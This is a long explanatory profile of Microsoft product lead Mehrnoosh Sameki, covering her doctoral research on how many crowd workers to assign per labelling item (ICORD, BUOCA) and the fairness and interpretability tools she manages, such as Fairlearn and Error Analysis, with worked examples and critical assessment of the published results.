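# Mehrnoosh Sameki: From Computer Science at Boston University to Responsible AI Tools at Microsoft

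## Education, posts and teaching

Mehrnoosh Sameki is a computer scientist and product manager at Microsoft. She works on responsible AI, the company's name for building and running AI systems under six principles. Most of her work there is on software that lets developers test these systems for unfairness, errors and unsafe output. She joined Microsoft after a doctorate at Boston University and a data science job in online retail. Since 2020 she has also held an adjunct teaching post at the university.

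Most public information about her career comes from her homepage and from the short speaker biographies that conferences publish with talks. Conferences seldom date these biographies, so the event's date is used instead, and some steps in her career have no date.

### Boston University and Google

Sameki earned her PhD in computer science at Boston University, advised by Professors Margrit Betke and Danna Gurari. She gives the thesis title on her homepage as *Accurate and Budget-Efficient Text, Image, and Video Analysis Systems Powered by the Crowd*, but no year. The research papers she lists there date from 2014 to 2018.

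"The crowd" in the title means crowdsourcing, or paying many online workers small sums to label data. A machine learning model usually learns from examples that somebody has already labeled with an answer, which might be "negative" for a tweet about a politician or an outline drawn around a cell in a microscope image. Researchers check workers' labels against ground truth, the labels they have agreed to treat as correct, which usually come from experts. Ground truth is less absolute than it sounds, because two biologists can draw the edge of the same cell differently, and whichever outline the researchers adopt becomes the standard for everyone else.

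Online workers make mistakes, so people who commission labels commonly buy several for the same item. Sameki and Lai (2019) describe the resulting compromise between the budget and the accuracy the buyer expects. Sameki studied that compromise in her thesis research, which examined how many workers should label each item.

As a student, Sameki also published a 2017 study with W. Feng and Betke of the assistive technologies used by people with quadriplegia caused by degenerative neurological disease. She lists it under usability testing, and it is closer than her labelling papers to a product manager's work of finding out how people get on with a tool.

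Her homepage also lists a research internship at Google and, under that heading, two papers written with A. Barua and P. Paritosh. *Rigorously Collecting Commonsense Judgments for Complex Question-Answer Content* appeared at a conference on human computation, the study of how to combine people's work with a computer's, in October 2015, so the internship work had begun by then. *QUEST: A Common Sense Approach to Annotating Q&A Content* appeared in July 2018 at the Collective Intelligence conference in Zurich.

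A commonsense judgment here is one that an ordinary reader can make without special training, such as whether a question asks for a fact or an opinion, or whether an answer would help the person who asked. These labels are harder to check than the outline of a cell, which a biologist can more or less settle, because no expert can settle what counts as helpful. When two workers disagree, both may have read the question sensibly, so much depends on how the researcher words the task.

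### Retail, then Microsoft

Before Microsoft, Sameki was a data scientist at Rue Gilt Groupe, the online retailer that runs the shopping sites Rue La La and Gilt. Her homepage and speaker profiles list no other data science employer and don't give the years she worked there. According to Data Council's conference profile, *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, she used data science and machine learning to raise revenue and personalise customers' shopping.

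Her homepage lists two standard techniques for that sort of personalisation among her skills. Collaborative filtering recommends a product to a customer because customers with similar histories chose it. Association rules identify products that people often buy together. She does not link either technique to her job at Rue Gilt Groupe, though both would have suited it.

By spring 2020, Sameki had finished her doctorate, held the retail job and moved to Microsoft, and she was already speaking in public about fairness. A University of Colorado class that term on algorithms that discriminate had "Dr. Mehrnoosh Sameki from Microsoft" as its guest. The class covered machine translation and criminal sentencing, among other cases, and how to make such algorithms fair, accountable and transparent.

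Her lowest-ranking Microsoft title, technical program manager, appears in Rise of AI's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, an undated conference profile. Its heading places her at Microsoft Research, but the text below describes her as running product work on interpretability (explaining why a model gave the answer it did) and fairness within Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building and running models. The text is very probably right, since her homepage, the Data Council profile and later profiles all put her in Azure Machine Learning, and no other profile mentions a post at Microsoft Research. The heading is most likely a mistake, although a short early period at Microsoft Research would also explain it.

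By the time of the Data Council profile, also undated, she was a senior technical program manager leading product work on InterpretML and Fairlearn, two free software packages for examining models, and on building them into Azure Machine Learning. If her promotions came in the usual order, both titles predate March 2023, when she had already reached the principal grade.

The evidence for that month is better. InfoQ's *Mehrnoosh Sameki* (2023), a profile that the software news site created on 14 March, lists her as "Principal PM Manager". So does QCon London's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, a page for the software conference where she spoke on 29 March and hosted a track on new trends in machine learning. In an interview with InfoQ the day before her talk, she called herself a "principal PM lead" and said that she led a product team. The two titles, used in the same week, must have referred to one job,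 so the exact wording after "principal" probably matters little.

Microsoft Ignite's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, a profile for the company's November 2024 conference, lists her as "Principal Product Lead". It doesn't indicate a promotion, and the change from "PM Manager" may be only a change of wording. But her work had changed, and she was now leading the evaluation of generative AI, the models that produce text, images or other content on request. In an undated video interview, Global AI Community also introduces her as product lead in Microsoft's responsible AI team.

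Her undated homepage also lists her as Principal Product Lead in Azure Machine Learning. The latest dated evidence of her post is a conference programme, QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), which announces her talk on open-source tools for testing and governing AI agents in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 16 December 2026. It again gives her title as "Principal PM Manager", but the biography in QCon AI's *Mehrnoosh Sameki* repeats the 2023 London one almost word for word, so the organisers may have carried over the old title. It is safe to say that she holds a principal-grade product post at Microsoft at the end of 2026, though her exact title is less certain.

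### What a product manager decides

"PM" can stand for program manager or product manager. Microsoft long used "program manager" for a job that most software companies call product management, and Sameki's work seems continuous under both titles. A product manager decides what a piece of software should do, who it is for, and which features the team should build first, and has a large say in when it is ready to release. Engineers decide how to build it, and write and maintain the code. Researchers develop new methods and test whether they work, often without a particular product in mind. These roles overlap, and some people do more than one, but a product manager may well lead a tool for years without writing much of its code.

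For a tool that checks a lending model for unfairness, a researcher might propose a new measure of unequal treatment and show when it gives misleading results. An engineer would make the calculation run on several million loan records. The product manager chooses which of many competing measures the tool shows first and what a bank's developer will see on the screen, perhaps a single number or a chart for each age group. She also decides which of two features to build if the engineers have time for only one before the release.

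One of Sameki's sessions at Microsoft Ignite in 2024 covered a real product that involves the same kind of choice. Developers fill in reports with key details about their AI applications and send them to a central inventory, where risk and compliance specialists can comment before an application goes live or audit it afterwards. Developers would like to fill in as little as possible, while the reviewers need enough detail to judge a system they did not build. Deciding what goes in the report is a product decision that has to come before the engineering.

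Most of the research methods on Sameki's homepage are ways of collecting evidence from users, which is where product managers get most of theirs. They include workplace interviews, diary studies and contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people do their ordinary work and asks about it as they go. To test an existing design, she lists usability tests and RITE studies, in which the team fixes a problem as soon as a few participants have run into it and tries the new version on the next ones. She also lists experiments and analysis of usage logs. This is an unusual amount of user research for someone with a doctorate in computer science, but her specialities at Boston University included human-computer interaction.

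The products in her charge serve Microsoft's six responsible AI principles. In plain words, and with the lending model again as the example, they are:

- **Fairness:** the model should not treat applicants worse because of a sensitive attribute such as gender or age.
- **Inclusiveness:** people with different backgrounds and abilities, including disabled people, should be able to use the service.
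- **Reliability and safety:** the model should work as intended, also on unusual applications, and should not cause harm when it fails.
- **Privacy and security:** the bank should protect applicants' personal data and keep attackers out.
- **Transparency:** people should be able to understand what the model does, how it reached a decision and where its limits lie.
- **Accountability:** identifiable people should answer for what the model does.

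These principles are too broad to guide a developer's daily work, so Microsoft has added a procedure for its own projects. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, Naval Tripathi, an engineering manager in the company's internal technology organisation, says its Office of Responsible AI set the principles and a step-by-step assessment. An internal tool logs every project and takes developers through an impact assessment at the start and a review at the end.

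A reviewer who wants to know whether a model is fair or reliable still needs measurements, which software of the kind Sameki manages can provide. Fairlearn, for example, addresses the first principle, and Error Analysis, which looks for the kinds of case a model gets wrong, addresses the third. Accountability is much harder to turn into software, because a tool can record who approved a system but cannot make that person answer for the consequences.

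### Teaching

Sameki says in the Ignite profile that she has been an adjunct assistant professor at Boston University since 2020. Adjuncts are non-permanent faculty who teach particular courses, usually alongside a main job elsewhere.

Boston University's *Topics Courses Archive* (2025), which covers the computer science department's special courses, confirms the start date. It lists Sameki as the instructor of "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in AI" in autumn 2020 and again in spring 2021. The course was for graduate students, or others with permission, who could program and already knew some machine learning. It covered fairness, interpretability and accountability, and drew on several disciplines. Students read current research, then applied open-source fairness and interpretability toolkits to public datasets from healthcare, finance and other fields. For example, a student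 might train a model to predict which patients will return to hospital, then check whether it misses more of them in one age group than in another.

Sameki calls the course "Responsible AI" on her homepage, which links to a syllabus. According to the Boston University syllabus, the class meets weekly. Sameki presents the topic for about 75 minutes, and the class then discusses one or two research papers. Students have to read the papers beforehand and hand in a one-page summary of the main points of each. She wants them to learn the recent research on accountability, interpretability and fairness, and to get better at presenting and debating it. The course is a reading seminar with practical work on real data. It is closely related to her work at Microsoft, where she managed fairness and interpretability packages.

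It is harder to establish how often she has taught the course. Her homepage lists it for "Spring" without a year. She does not appear in the department's archive after spring 2021, but she may have taught the course since then. The archive has no entries for autumn 2021 or spring 2022, and it covers only special courses, so it would not include the class if it had moved into the regular catalogue. Her biographies for QCon London in 2023 and QCon AI in 2026 both describe her as currently teaching responsible AI at the university, though the second largely copies the first.

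Other people at Boston University teach courses with similar names. In autumn 2025, Mark Bun and Adam Smith taught "Responsible AI", a more mathematical course for advanced undergraduates that also covered data privacy and strategic behaviour. *Responsible AI, Law, Ethics & Society* is a separate Boston University course that brings computing students together with law and public policy students from several institutions.

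Outside the university, Sameki develops teaching material and lectures for Break Through Tech, a programme that helps women and other under-represented students into technology careers. In the Ignite profile, she describes her role as helping under-represented women towards careers in data science. She is also, according to the profile, on the 2024 list of Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, which Women in AI Ethics publishes to draw attention to women working in the field.

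## Doctoral research: how many workers should label each item

On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters (the people who commission labels) typically set the same number of workers for every item manually, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). They usually choose an odd number, often five or seven, and keep the answer that most workers give, a method called majority voting.

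Assigning the same number of workers to every item wastes money on easy ones. If a tweet says that its writer will vote for Bernie Sanders, five workers will almost certainly give the same answer, so the last four add little. On a sarcastic tweet, five may be too few. Sameki spent much of her doctorate looking for ways to tell easy items from hard ones early enough to save money.

### Outlining cells

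In 2015 it was unclear whether online workers could outline a cell in a microscope image at all. *How to Collect Segmentations for Biomedical Images?*, which Sameki wrote with Gurari, Theriault and eight others, tested this by collecting outlines of 305 objects, mostly cells, from ten experts, 58 online workers and six computer programs. Each drawing's score was the area inside both it and the ground-truth outline, divided by the area inside either, so a perfect match scored 1. The median score was 0.85 for the experts, 0.82 for the online workers and 0.36 for the programs. The workers earned two cents a drawing.

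The experts had an advantage because the ground truth was a majority vote of their own drawings, so the workers may have been even closer to them in accuracy than the scores show. The programs used older techniques, such as separating dark pixels from light ones, so their score doesn't show how well today's software would do.

Sameki led a second study that year, *Characterizing Image Segmentation Behavior of the Crowd*, on how workers draw. She, Gurari and Betke collected 2,025 drawings of 405 images, some biomedical and some of everyday things such as birds and buildings. Workers who took longer drew better outlines on the everyday images but worse ones on the biomedical images, where the drawings with the most mouse clicks were also the least accurate. The researchers suspected that careful workers understood the edge they were following in a picture of a bird but not in a picture of a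 cell. Time and clicks therefore aren't a general sign of quality, and any program that uses them has to learn separately what they indicate for each kind of image.

In a follow-up paper, *Investigating the Influence of Data Familiarity*, Gurari, Sameki and Betke found that gross errors were three to five times as common on everyday images as on biomedical ones. Most of the worst errors came from unclear tasks, which is a reason to check the item before blaming the worker. Asked to outline the main object in a picture of eggs in a basket, one worker might outline a single egg and another the whole basket. Workers also drew better outlines, and drew them faster, when the researchers turned the everyday images upside down.

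### Buying labels one round at a time

Sameki's next system, ICORD (Intelligent Collection of Redundant Data), determines after each drawing whether to buy another. It measures the outline's shape, the brightness of the image, and the worker's time and clicks. A model trained on earlier drawings uses these measurements to predict how well the outline would overlap with an expert's. If the prediction falls below a set threshold, the system collects a drawing from another worker; otherwise, it stops.

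In *ICORD* (2016), Sameki, Gurari and Betke tested the system on 270 cells, with five drawings of each. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of a standard method that combined all the drawings, and it needed 27% to 50% of the time and money. On their conference poster, Sameki and colleagues called the quality "the same", which slightly overstates the result if the gap can reach three points.

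For *Dynamic Allocation of Crowd Contributions for Sentiment Analysis* (2016), Sameki, Gentil and colleagues collected 1,000 tweets from February 2016 about the presidential candidates Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Two experts in political communication agreed on the correct labels, and at least five workers judged each tweet as positive, neutral or negative about each candidate it mentioned.

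If the first three workers agree, two more cannot outvote them. A requester can therefore buy three labels per item, add two only when the three disagree, and get the same majority as if five workers had labelled every item. The researchers proved this with algebra. On the tweets they studied, this method cut the number of labels by 19%, from 5,000 to 4,058, without reducing accuracy.

They also tried to guess in advance which tweets would be difficult. Their hand-built decision tree, a series of questions about each tweet, asked whether it mentioned several candidates, contained a link, was very short or showed signs of sarcasm such as "lol". The tree then assigned two, three, five or seven workers. The results were disappointing:

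| Method | Labels bought | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers per tweet | 3,000 | 0.612 |
| Decision tree alone | 3,907 | 0.624 |
| Decision tree, with a second round on disagreement | 3,608 | 0.643 |
| Five workers per tweet | 5,000 | 0.653 |

The agreement score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The tree alone used 907 more labels than assigning three workers to every tweet, and it improved accuracy very little. Adding a second round reduced the number of labels and improved accuracy, so the workers' disagreement was a better guide to difficulty than the researchers' rules. Rules about Clinton and Trump would also be useless for a dataset on other topics.

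### BUOCA

BUOCA, or budget-optimized crowd worker allocation, replaces those rules with a calculation. Sameki, Sha Lai and colleagues released the method in a January 2019 preprint, *BUOCA*. Lai, another computer scientist at Boston University, was equal first author with Sameki.

The preprint came out well after Sameki's doctorate. Boston University's *Mehrnoosh Sameki defended her PhD thesis* (2017) is dated 2 August 2017, so the thesis cannot contain the paper in its published form. It may well contain an earlier version, since Sameki lists a 2017 conference paper on budget-optimized allocation for political tweets. The "text, image and video" in the thesis title also fit her work on tweets, cell outlines, and CrowdTrack, a 2016 system for following cells through a sequence of images. ICORD and the 2016 tweet study are likely parts of the thesis, though the title alone is not proof.

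BUOCA starts from p, the chance that one worker gives the same answer as the experts on a particular item. Three workers reach the right majority if all three match the experts, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For any odd number of workers n, the chance of a correct majority is:

q(n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i from (n + 1)/2 to n

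Here i is the number of workers who match the experts, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n workers they are. The method then runs as follows:

1. Experts and a fixed number of workers, five or seven in the tweet experiments, label every item in a pilot dataset.
2. For each item, the researchers estimate p as the share of workers who matched the experts. If six out of seven did, p is about 0.86.
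3. The program gives every item one worker.
4. It works out how much q would rise on each item with two more workers, and gives two to the item with the largest rise. Adding two keeps the number odd.
5. It repeats step 4 until the budget runs out or no item would gain.

An invented example with four tweets shows how this works. The table gives the chance of a correct majority on each.

| Tweet | One worker (p) | Three workers | Five workers |
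|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| B | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

With one worker per tweet, the average expected accuracy is 0.650. Tweet B gains most from two more workers (0.084), so BUOCA gives it the first pair. Tweet A gets the next pair (0.072). Tweet B then gets another, because a second pair there adds 0.053, while a first pair for tweet C would add 0.048. The ten labels are now split 3, 5, 1 and 1, and the average expected accuracy is about 0.702. Putting three workers on every tweet would take twelve labels and give 0.689, which BUOCA had already reached with eight.

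Tweet D is the hardest and gets only one worker. Each worker is more likely to be wrong than right about it, so a larger group is even more likely to settle on the wrong answer. BUOCA gives the extra workers to items of middling difficulty, so the researchers' description of it as sending more workers to items that need extra scrutiny is only partly true. Using one worker is the least bad choice BUOCA has for tweet D. A requester who could identify such a tweet would do better to send it to an expert, but BUOCA does not include that option.

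A real tweet of this kind in the 2016 study complained of "hypocrisy" because outside groups had spent twice as much supporting Sanders as promoting Clinton. The experts judged it positive towards Clinton, but all five workers judged it neutral. Many readers would agree with the workers. A low p can mean that the workers misread an item or that the ground truth is open to dispute.

### Why taking the largest gain works

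When p is above 0.5, each extra pair of workers on an item adds less under majority voting than the pair before. On tweet B, the gain is 0.084 from the first extra pair and 0.053 from the second. This matters because the program always takes the largest immediate gain. If an item gained nothing from its first extra pair but a great deal from its second, the program would never assign either pair.

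In the BUOCA paper, Sameki and colleagues prove that each extra pair an item receives adds less expected accuracy than the pair before it. The gain from one pair, divided by the gain from the previous pair, is 2p(1 − p)(2m + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of the earlier pair (1 for an item's first extra pair, 2 for its second, and so on). Since p(1 − p) is less than a quarter whenever p is not 0.5, and (2m + 1)/(m + 1) is always less than 2, the ratio is always less than 1. A small gain is therefore never followed by a larger one for the same item, so no other way of spending the same budget has a higher expected accuracy.

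The paper claims diminishing returns for p below 0.5 as well, which is a small error. In that range, each extra pair of workers does harm, though less than the pair before it. The proof still holds because the program never adds workers to those items.

The guarantee rests on the simplifying assumptions that workers answer independently and that each has the same chance of being right about a given item. If they discussed their answers on a forum, a second opinion would be worth much less than the formula implies. The formula also counts an answer only as right or wrong, whereas the tweets had three possible answers. If four out of seven workers are wrong but split evenly between two wrong answers, the right answer wins with three votes.

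The estimate of p is also rough. With seven workers, p is 0.57 if four match the experts and 0.43 if three do. One worker's answer can therefore determine whether BUOCA considers more workers for a tweet or never adds any.

### Predicting the number for new items

BUOCA can only allocate workers to items that experts have already labelled, and those items no longer need workers. Its companion, BUOCA-ML, is meant for new items. This machine learning model is trained on BUOCA's allocations to predict from an item's features whether it needs one, three, five or seven workers.

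For tweets, the features are the words, with distinctive ones weighted more heavily, and seven signs of sarcasm, including quotation marks, words in capitals and laughter. For cells, the model runs after one worker has submitted a drawing and uses much the same measurements as ICORD. This requires no extra drawings, because every image needs at least one.

BUOCA's allocations are difficult for a model to learn from. The one-worker group, which the researchers describe as easy items, also includes items like tweet D, which most workers get wrong. The model therefore has to learn to assign one worker to both the clearest tweets and the most misleading ones, which probably have little in common.

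### How much it saved

The researchers first ran BUOCA by itself on 970 of the tweets from the 2016 study. It matched the accuracy of three workers per tweet for about $88 less and that of five workers for about $175 less. At five cents a label, assigning three or five workers to every tweet would have cost $145.50 or $242.50, so BUOCA saved 60% and 72%. But it used the experts' answers to decide where to send the workers, and a requester with new tweets would not have those answers, so the savings are best read as an upper limit.

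For BUOCA-ML, the researchers collected 5,000 tweets from the night of the third presidential debate, 19 October 2016, half mentioning Clinton and half Trump. Seven workers labelled each tweet, and the majority vote of three experts served as the ground truth. For each of five budgets, the researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the tweets, predicted allocations for the rest, and repeated this with a different fifth held out until every tweet had a prediction. In the two cases they single out, using the model to allocate workers was about half a point more accurate than assigning three to every tweet and needed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 fewer labels. Three workers per tweet would take 15,000 labels, so this is a modest reduction of around 7% to 13%.

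In a stricter test, they set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 tweets and trained the model on the other 4,000:

| Method | Labels bought | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers per tweet | 3,000 | 0.72 |
| BUOCA-ML | 3,561 | 0.77 |
| Five workers per tweet | 5,000 | 0.78 |
| Seven workers per tweet | 7,000 | 0.80 |

The paper's headline saving of 49% comes from comparing BUOCA-ML with seven workers per tweet, and accuracy fell by three points. In the more useful comparison, with five workers per tweet, BUOCA-ML used 29% fewer labels and lost one point. A requester could use the same number of labels, about 3,560, by assigning five workers to each of 280 randomly chosen tweets and three to each of the rest, which should score about 0.74. By that measure, BUOCA-ML's choice of tweets added about three points.

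However, the test was a simulation. The researchers used labels they had already collected, rather than hiring workers based on the model's output. They also didn't compare BUOCA-ML with the two-round method from 2016, which needs no training and loses no accuracy, although they suggest combining the two ideas in future work.

The pilot also costs money. Collecting seven labels for each of the 4,000 training tweets cost $1,400 at five cents a label, not counting the experts' time. That makes sense only for a much larger collection. The researchers had in mind the almost 130,000 tweets they had gathered during the debate, which would have cost about $19,500 to label with three workers each.

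On the 270 cell images, BUOCA-ML scored 0.80 with 382 drawings, 34% fewer than the 580 BUOCA used to score 0.82. The comparison is with BUOCA's own allocation at the point where the researchers stopped it to train the model, rather than with the kind of fixed scheme requesters normally use. BUOCA's allocation already averaged only about two drawings per image. The proof of optimality doesn't directly apply here, because it concerns answers that are right or wrong, and outlines can be partly right.

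When the researchers gave BUOCA-ML and ICORD the same budget, BUOCA-ML was up to three points more accurate on both types of microscope image. They still recommended ICORD for requesters who want to save money but have no fixed budget, because it is simpler to set up. Their advice seems sensible, because the difference was small and was measured on only 119 images of one type and 151 of the other.

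### Later work on the same question

Some of her co-authors have continued this research without her. In *Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation*, Lai, Ishwar and Betke (2026) apply a revised method to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They report advantages over a leading commercial product, though the results come from simulations that used a machine learning system in place of the workers.

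Other researchers now divide the labelling between people and language models. *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba, 2026) uses an item's features to estimate how accurately people and models would each label it, then assigns the work within limits such as a maximum number of items per person. This is close to the idea behind BUOCA-ML, but the method also chooses who or what labels each item.

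The budget problem also arises when language models grade the output of other models. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget among model judges that differ in price and reliability, when some answers are harder to score than others. BUOCA would be difficult to use there because its pilot needs correct answers for comparison, and these are often not readily available for generative AI.

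## Tools for finding unfairness and errors in predictive models

Sameki's doctoral research dealt with the labels used to train models. At Microsoft she turned to testing trained predictive models, which output a class or a number. Developers need this testing to learn how a model makes its predictions and for whom it works poorly. She has worked on four free tools for this purpose: InterpretML, Fairlearn, Error Analysis and the Responsible AI Dashboard.

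### InterpretML

InterpretML measures how much each feature, such as an applicant's income or age, influences a model's predictions. A developer supplies a table of past cases and an existing model, if there is one. InterpretML then ranks the features, either for the model as a whole or for one person's result.

In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) distinguish "glassbox" models, which people can read directly, from "blackbox" methods, which explain models too complicated to read. Blackbox methods often change a model's inputs and record how its predictions change.

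The package's own glassbox model is the Explainable Boosting Machine. It gives each feature a separate score and adds the scores up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted outcome, β₀ is a starting score, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score for this person's value of feature j. For a yes-or-no outcome, g turns a probability into the logarithm of the odds. During training, the program adjusts one feature's scores at a time in very small steps, so that the order of the features does not matter. It can also add scores for pairs of features that matter in combination.

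Suppose a loan applicant's score starts at −0.5, gains 1.2 for income, and loses 0.9 for existing debts and 0.3 for a short time in their job. The total is −0.5, which means a 38% predicted chance of repaying. Debts counted most against the applicant. This explanation is exact because the model used these numbers to make its prediction.

A readable model can be nearly as accurate as a less readable one. Nori and colleagues scored methods on five datasets by the chance that each would rank a random positive case above a random negative one. On census incomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928 and XGBoost, a popular method that is much harder to read, scored 0.922. On credit fraud, the scores were 0.975 and 0.981. The researchers left every method at its default settings, so careful tuning could change the order.

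### Fairlearn and two measures of fairness

Fairlearn compares how a model treats different groups. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairlearn* that the developer supplies, for each person, the correct answer, the model's prediction and a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The program calculates a chosen measure for each group and the differences or ratios between groups.

The hard part is choosing the measure. In an invented case, a company uses a model to hire from 100 men and 100 women:

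| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants hired | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring rate, all applicants | 40% | 24% |
| Hiring rate, qualified applicants | 80% | 80% |

**Demographic parity** requires the same hiring rate for every group. The model fails this test by 16 percentage points. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* also defines a ratio version, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest, which is 0.6 here.

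**Equalized odds** requires that qualified people be hired at the same rate in every group, and that unqualified people also be hired at the same rate in every group. The model passes because it hires 80% of qualified men, 80% of qualified women, and no unqualified people.

The two measures give different results because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. If a model selects a share t of qualified applicants and a share u of unqualified ones in both groups, the gap in overall hiring rates is (t − u) times the gap in the share qualified. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points. Both measures can be satisfied only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be hired. The company could reach demographic parity by hiring 40 women, but at least ten of them would be unqualified. It could also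 reach parity by hiring only 24 men, which would mean turning away 26 qualified men.

Equalized odds also requires someone to label who is qualified. If those labels came from managers who underrated women, the model could satisfy equalized odds while repeating the managers' mistakes. Demographic parity avoids that problem because it doesn't use the labels, but this means it also doesn't account for any real difference in qualifications.

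Fairlearn has methods for reducing a gap at three stages. Before training, it can remove the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the other features. During training, it can give some cases more weight and retrain the model, typically for 10 to 20 rounds, until the model meets the chosen fairness limit. This method needs the sensitive attribute only during training. After training, Fairlearn can set a separate cut-off score for each group. A bank using separate cut-offs has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the project's white paper, Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), warns that this may be inappropriate or illegal.

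Sameki also helped write *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper by Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. It lists harms that banks should anticipate, including predatory loans and violations of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Error Analysis

A model can be accurate on average and still fail nearly every time for one group. In InfoQ's *Mehrnoosh Sameki on Responsible AI*, a March 2023 interview in London, Sameki imagines a model that is 95% accurate overall but wrong 95% of the time for Middle Eastern women under 40. If the data contains few such women, the model's errors for them barely lower its overall accuracy.

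Error Analysis takes a model, a test dataset and the correct answers, and finds cohorts (subsets of the data with shared features) where errors concentrate. Developers can view a heatmap of error rates for one or two features they choose. If they don't know which features to choose, the program can build a decision tree, using the splits that best separate errors from correct predictions. The tree shows each cohort's error rate, its share of all errors and its number of cases.

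Besmira Nushi (2021), in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, demonstrates Error Analysis on a model that predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. The model was wrong for 23.65% of all people. It was wrong for 96.77% of married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above $4,401. Nushi, then a Microsoft researcher, found that the data contained relatively few people with that much education, and that most of them earned over $50,000, unlike the other people in the data. The demonstration model had only three decision trees, so a serious model would probably have less extreme error rates.

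A search through many cohorts will turn up some, especially small ones, that look bad only by chance, so developers should check a suspicious cohort on fresh data.

Sameki recommends Error Analysis to companies that are not allowed to collect sensitive attributes. Reducing errors in the worst-performing cohorts may help a disadvantaged group whose members share the features that define those cohorts. It's a reasonable second choice, but the company still can't measure the gap between men and women if it doesn't know each person's gender.

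### The Responsible AI Dashboard

The dashboard puts these tools in one interface. According to Microsoft's documentation, it covers performance and fairness, data exploration, interpretability, error analysis, counterfactual analysis and causal inference. It works with almost any model that a developer can call from Python, the most common programming language in machine learning.

Counterfactual analysis finds the smallest change to a case that would reverse the model's prediction. For a rejected borrower, it might show that the model would have approved the same application with $2,000 less debt. Causal analysis uses past records to estimate what an action would do in the real world, such as whether paying off debt makes people more likely to repay a new loan.

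These answers can differ. A model may give great weight to an applicant's postcode even though moving house would not make anyone a more reliable borrower. The causal estimate also needs stronger assumptions. If people with secure jobs are more likely both to pay off old debts and to repay new ones, and the records don't include job security, the analysis will overstate the effect of paying off old debts.

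The package trackers piwheels' *fairlearn* and *azureml-responsibleai*, Ecosyste.ms and Safety's *Responsibleai* give the latest state of each project:

| Project | First public date | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Version 0.2.0, 21 June 2018 | Version 0.14.0, 7 June 2026 |
| InterpretML | Open-source release, May 2019 | 59 releases by May 2026 |
| Error Analysis | Launch post, 18 February 2021 | Part of the dashboard |
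| Responsible AI Dashboard | Launch post, 7 December 2021 | Open-source package at version 0.36.0 in April 2025; Azure package at version 1.62.0, 25 February 2026 |

Fairlearn is still active. It is harder to tell whether the dashboard is, because the package released in 2026 is the one for Microsoft's own cloud service, and a new version doesn't necessarily add features.

### Sameki's views on fairness

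In the InfoQ interview, Sameki advises teams to start with the harm they fear. A system might withhold jobs or loans from a group, work less well for its members, or demean them or leave them out. She asks clients what a disaster would look like and chooses a fairness measure to match. In the hiring case, a company would choose demographic parity if it most feared ending up with few women, or equalized odds if it most feared overlooking qualified women more often than qualified men.

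She defines fairness as treating "similarly situated people the same" regardless of sensitive attributes. According to Microsoft's white paper, Fairlearn tests only for fairness between groups, not between individuals. The invented company would pass equalized odds even if it had no good reason for turning away six qualified women while hiring 24 others.

Sameki also wants companies to keep sensitive attributes for testing, where the law allows, even if they leave them out of training. Other features can reveal the same information. In a hiring project she worked on, time out of the labour market revealed gender, because women often took longer parental leave. A model trained without gender could still have used it indirectly, and nobody could have measured the effect without gender in the test data.

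When fairness and accuracy conflict, Sameki lets stakeholders choose. Fairlearn can produce several versions of a model and plot each one's accuracy against its fairness, so a team can see the trade-off. It might give up five per cent of performance for a large gain in fairness, though sometimes a fairer model works better for everyone. It matters who "the stakeholders in the room" are, because at a bank they are likely to include managers and lawyers but probably not the people who are refused loans.

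Sameki says that developers can improve fairness but never guarantee it. The hiring case supports her, since no model could have satisfied both measures without ignoring qualifications. Unfairness can also come from the data. She describes loan records in which every young applicant was rejected, so a model trained on them would learn to associate youth with rejection. Weerts and colleagues also reject the idea that a system can be fully "de-biased", and add that sometimes the right decision is not to use the system.

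### Can added explanations keep a complex model transparent?

An explanation added to a model afterwards is a simpler description of it and can be wrong. Sameki therefore goes too far in telling InfoQ that developers "won't lose transparency anymore by using more complex models" because explanation methods can treat the model as an opaque box. Nushi writes that explanations of a whole model only "approximate" its behaviour. InterpretML's project page uses the phrase "exact explanations" only for the Explainable Boosting Machine, which it contrasts with blackbox models.

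Partial dependence, one of the blackbox methods in InterpretML, can hide a feature's effect. It changes one feature for everyone and plots the average prediction. Suppose a lending model raises homeowners' scores as their debt grows and lowers renters' scores by the same amount. If half the applicants are homeowners, the two effects cancel out and the plot is flat, so debt appears not to matter even though it affects every applicant.

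A developer who also examined individual applicants would probably notice the problem, so added explanations are still useful for finding mistakes. They are a weaker basis for telling applicants why the bank rejected them. Even an exact explanation describes only the model and doesn't establish that debt causes people to default.

She gives developers better advice when she tells them to start with a simple model, check where it fails, and move to a complex one only if necessary. The small accuracy gaps that Nori and colleagues measured support this, at least for data in tables. Their result doesn't extend to images and free text, because a single pixel or word rarely has a meaning that a separate score could capture.

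### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

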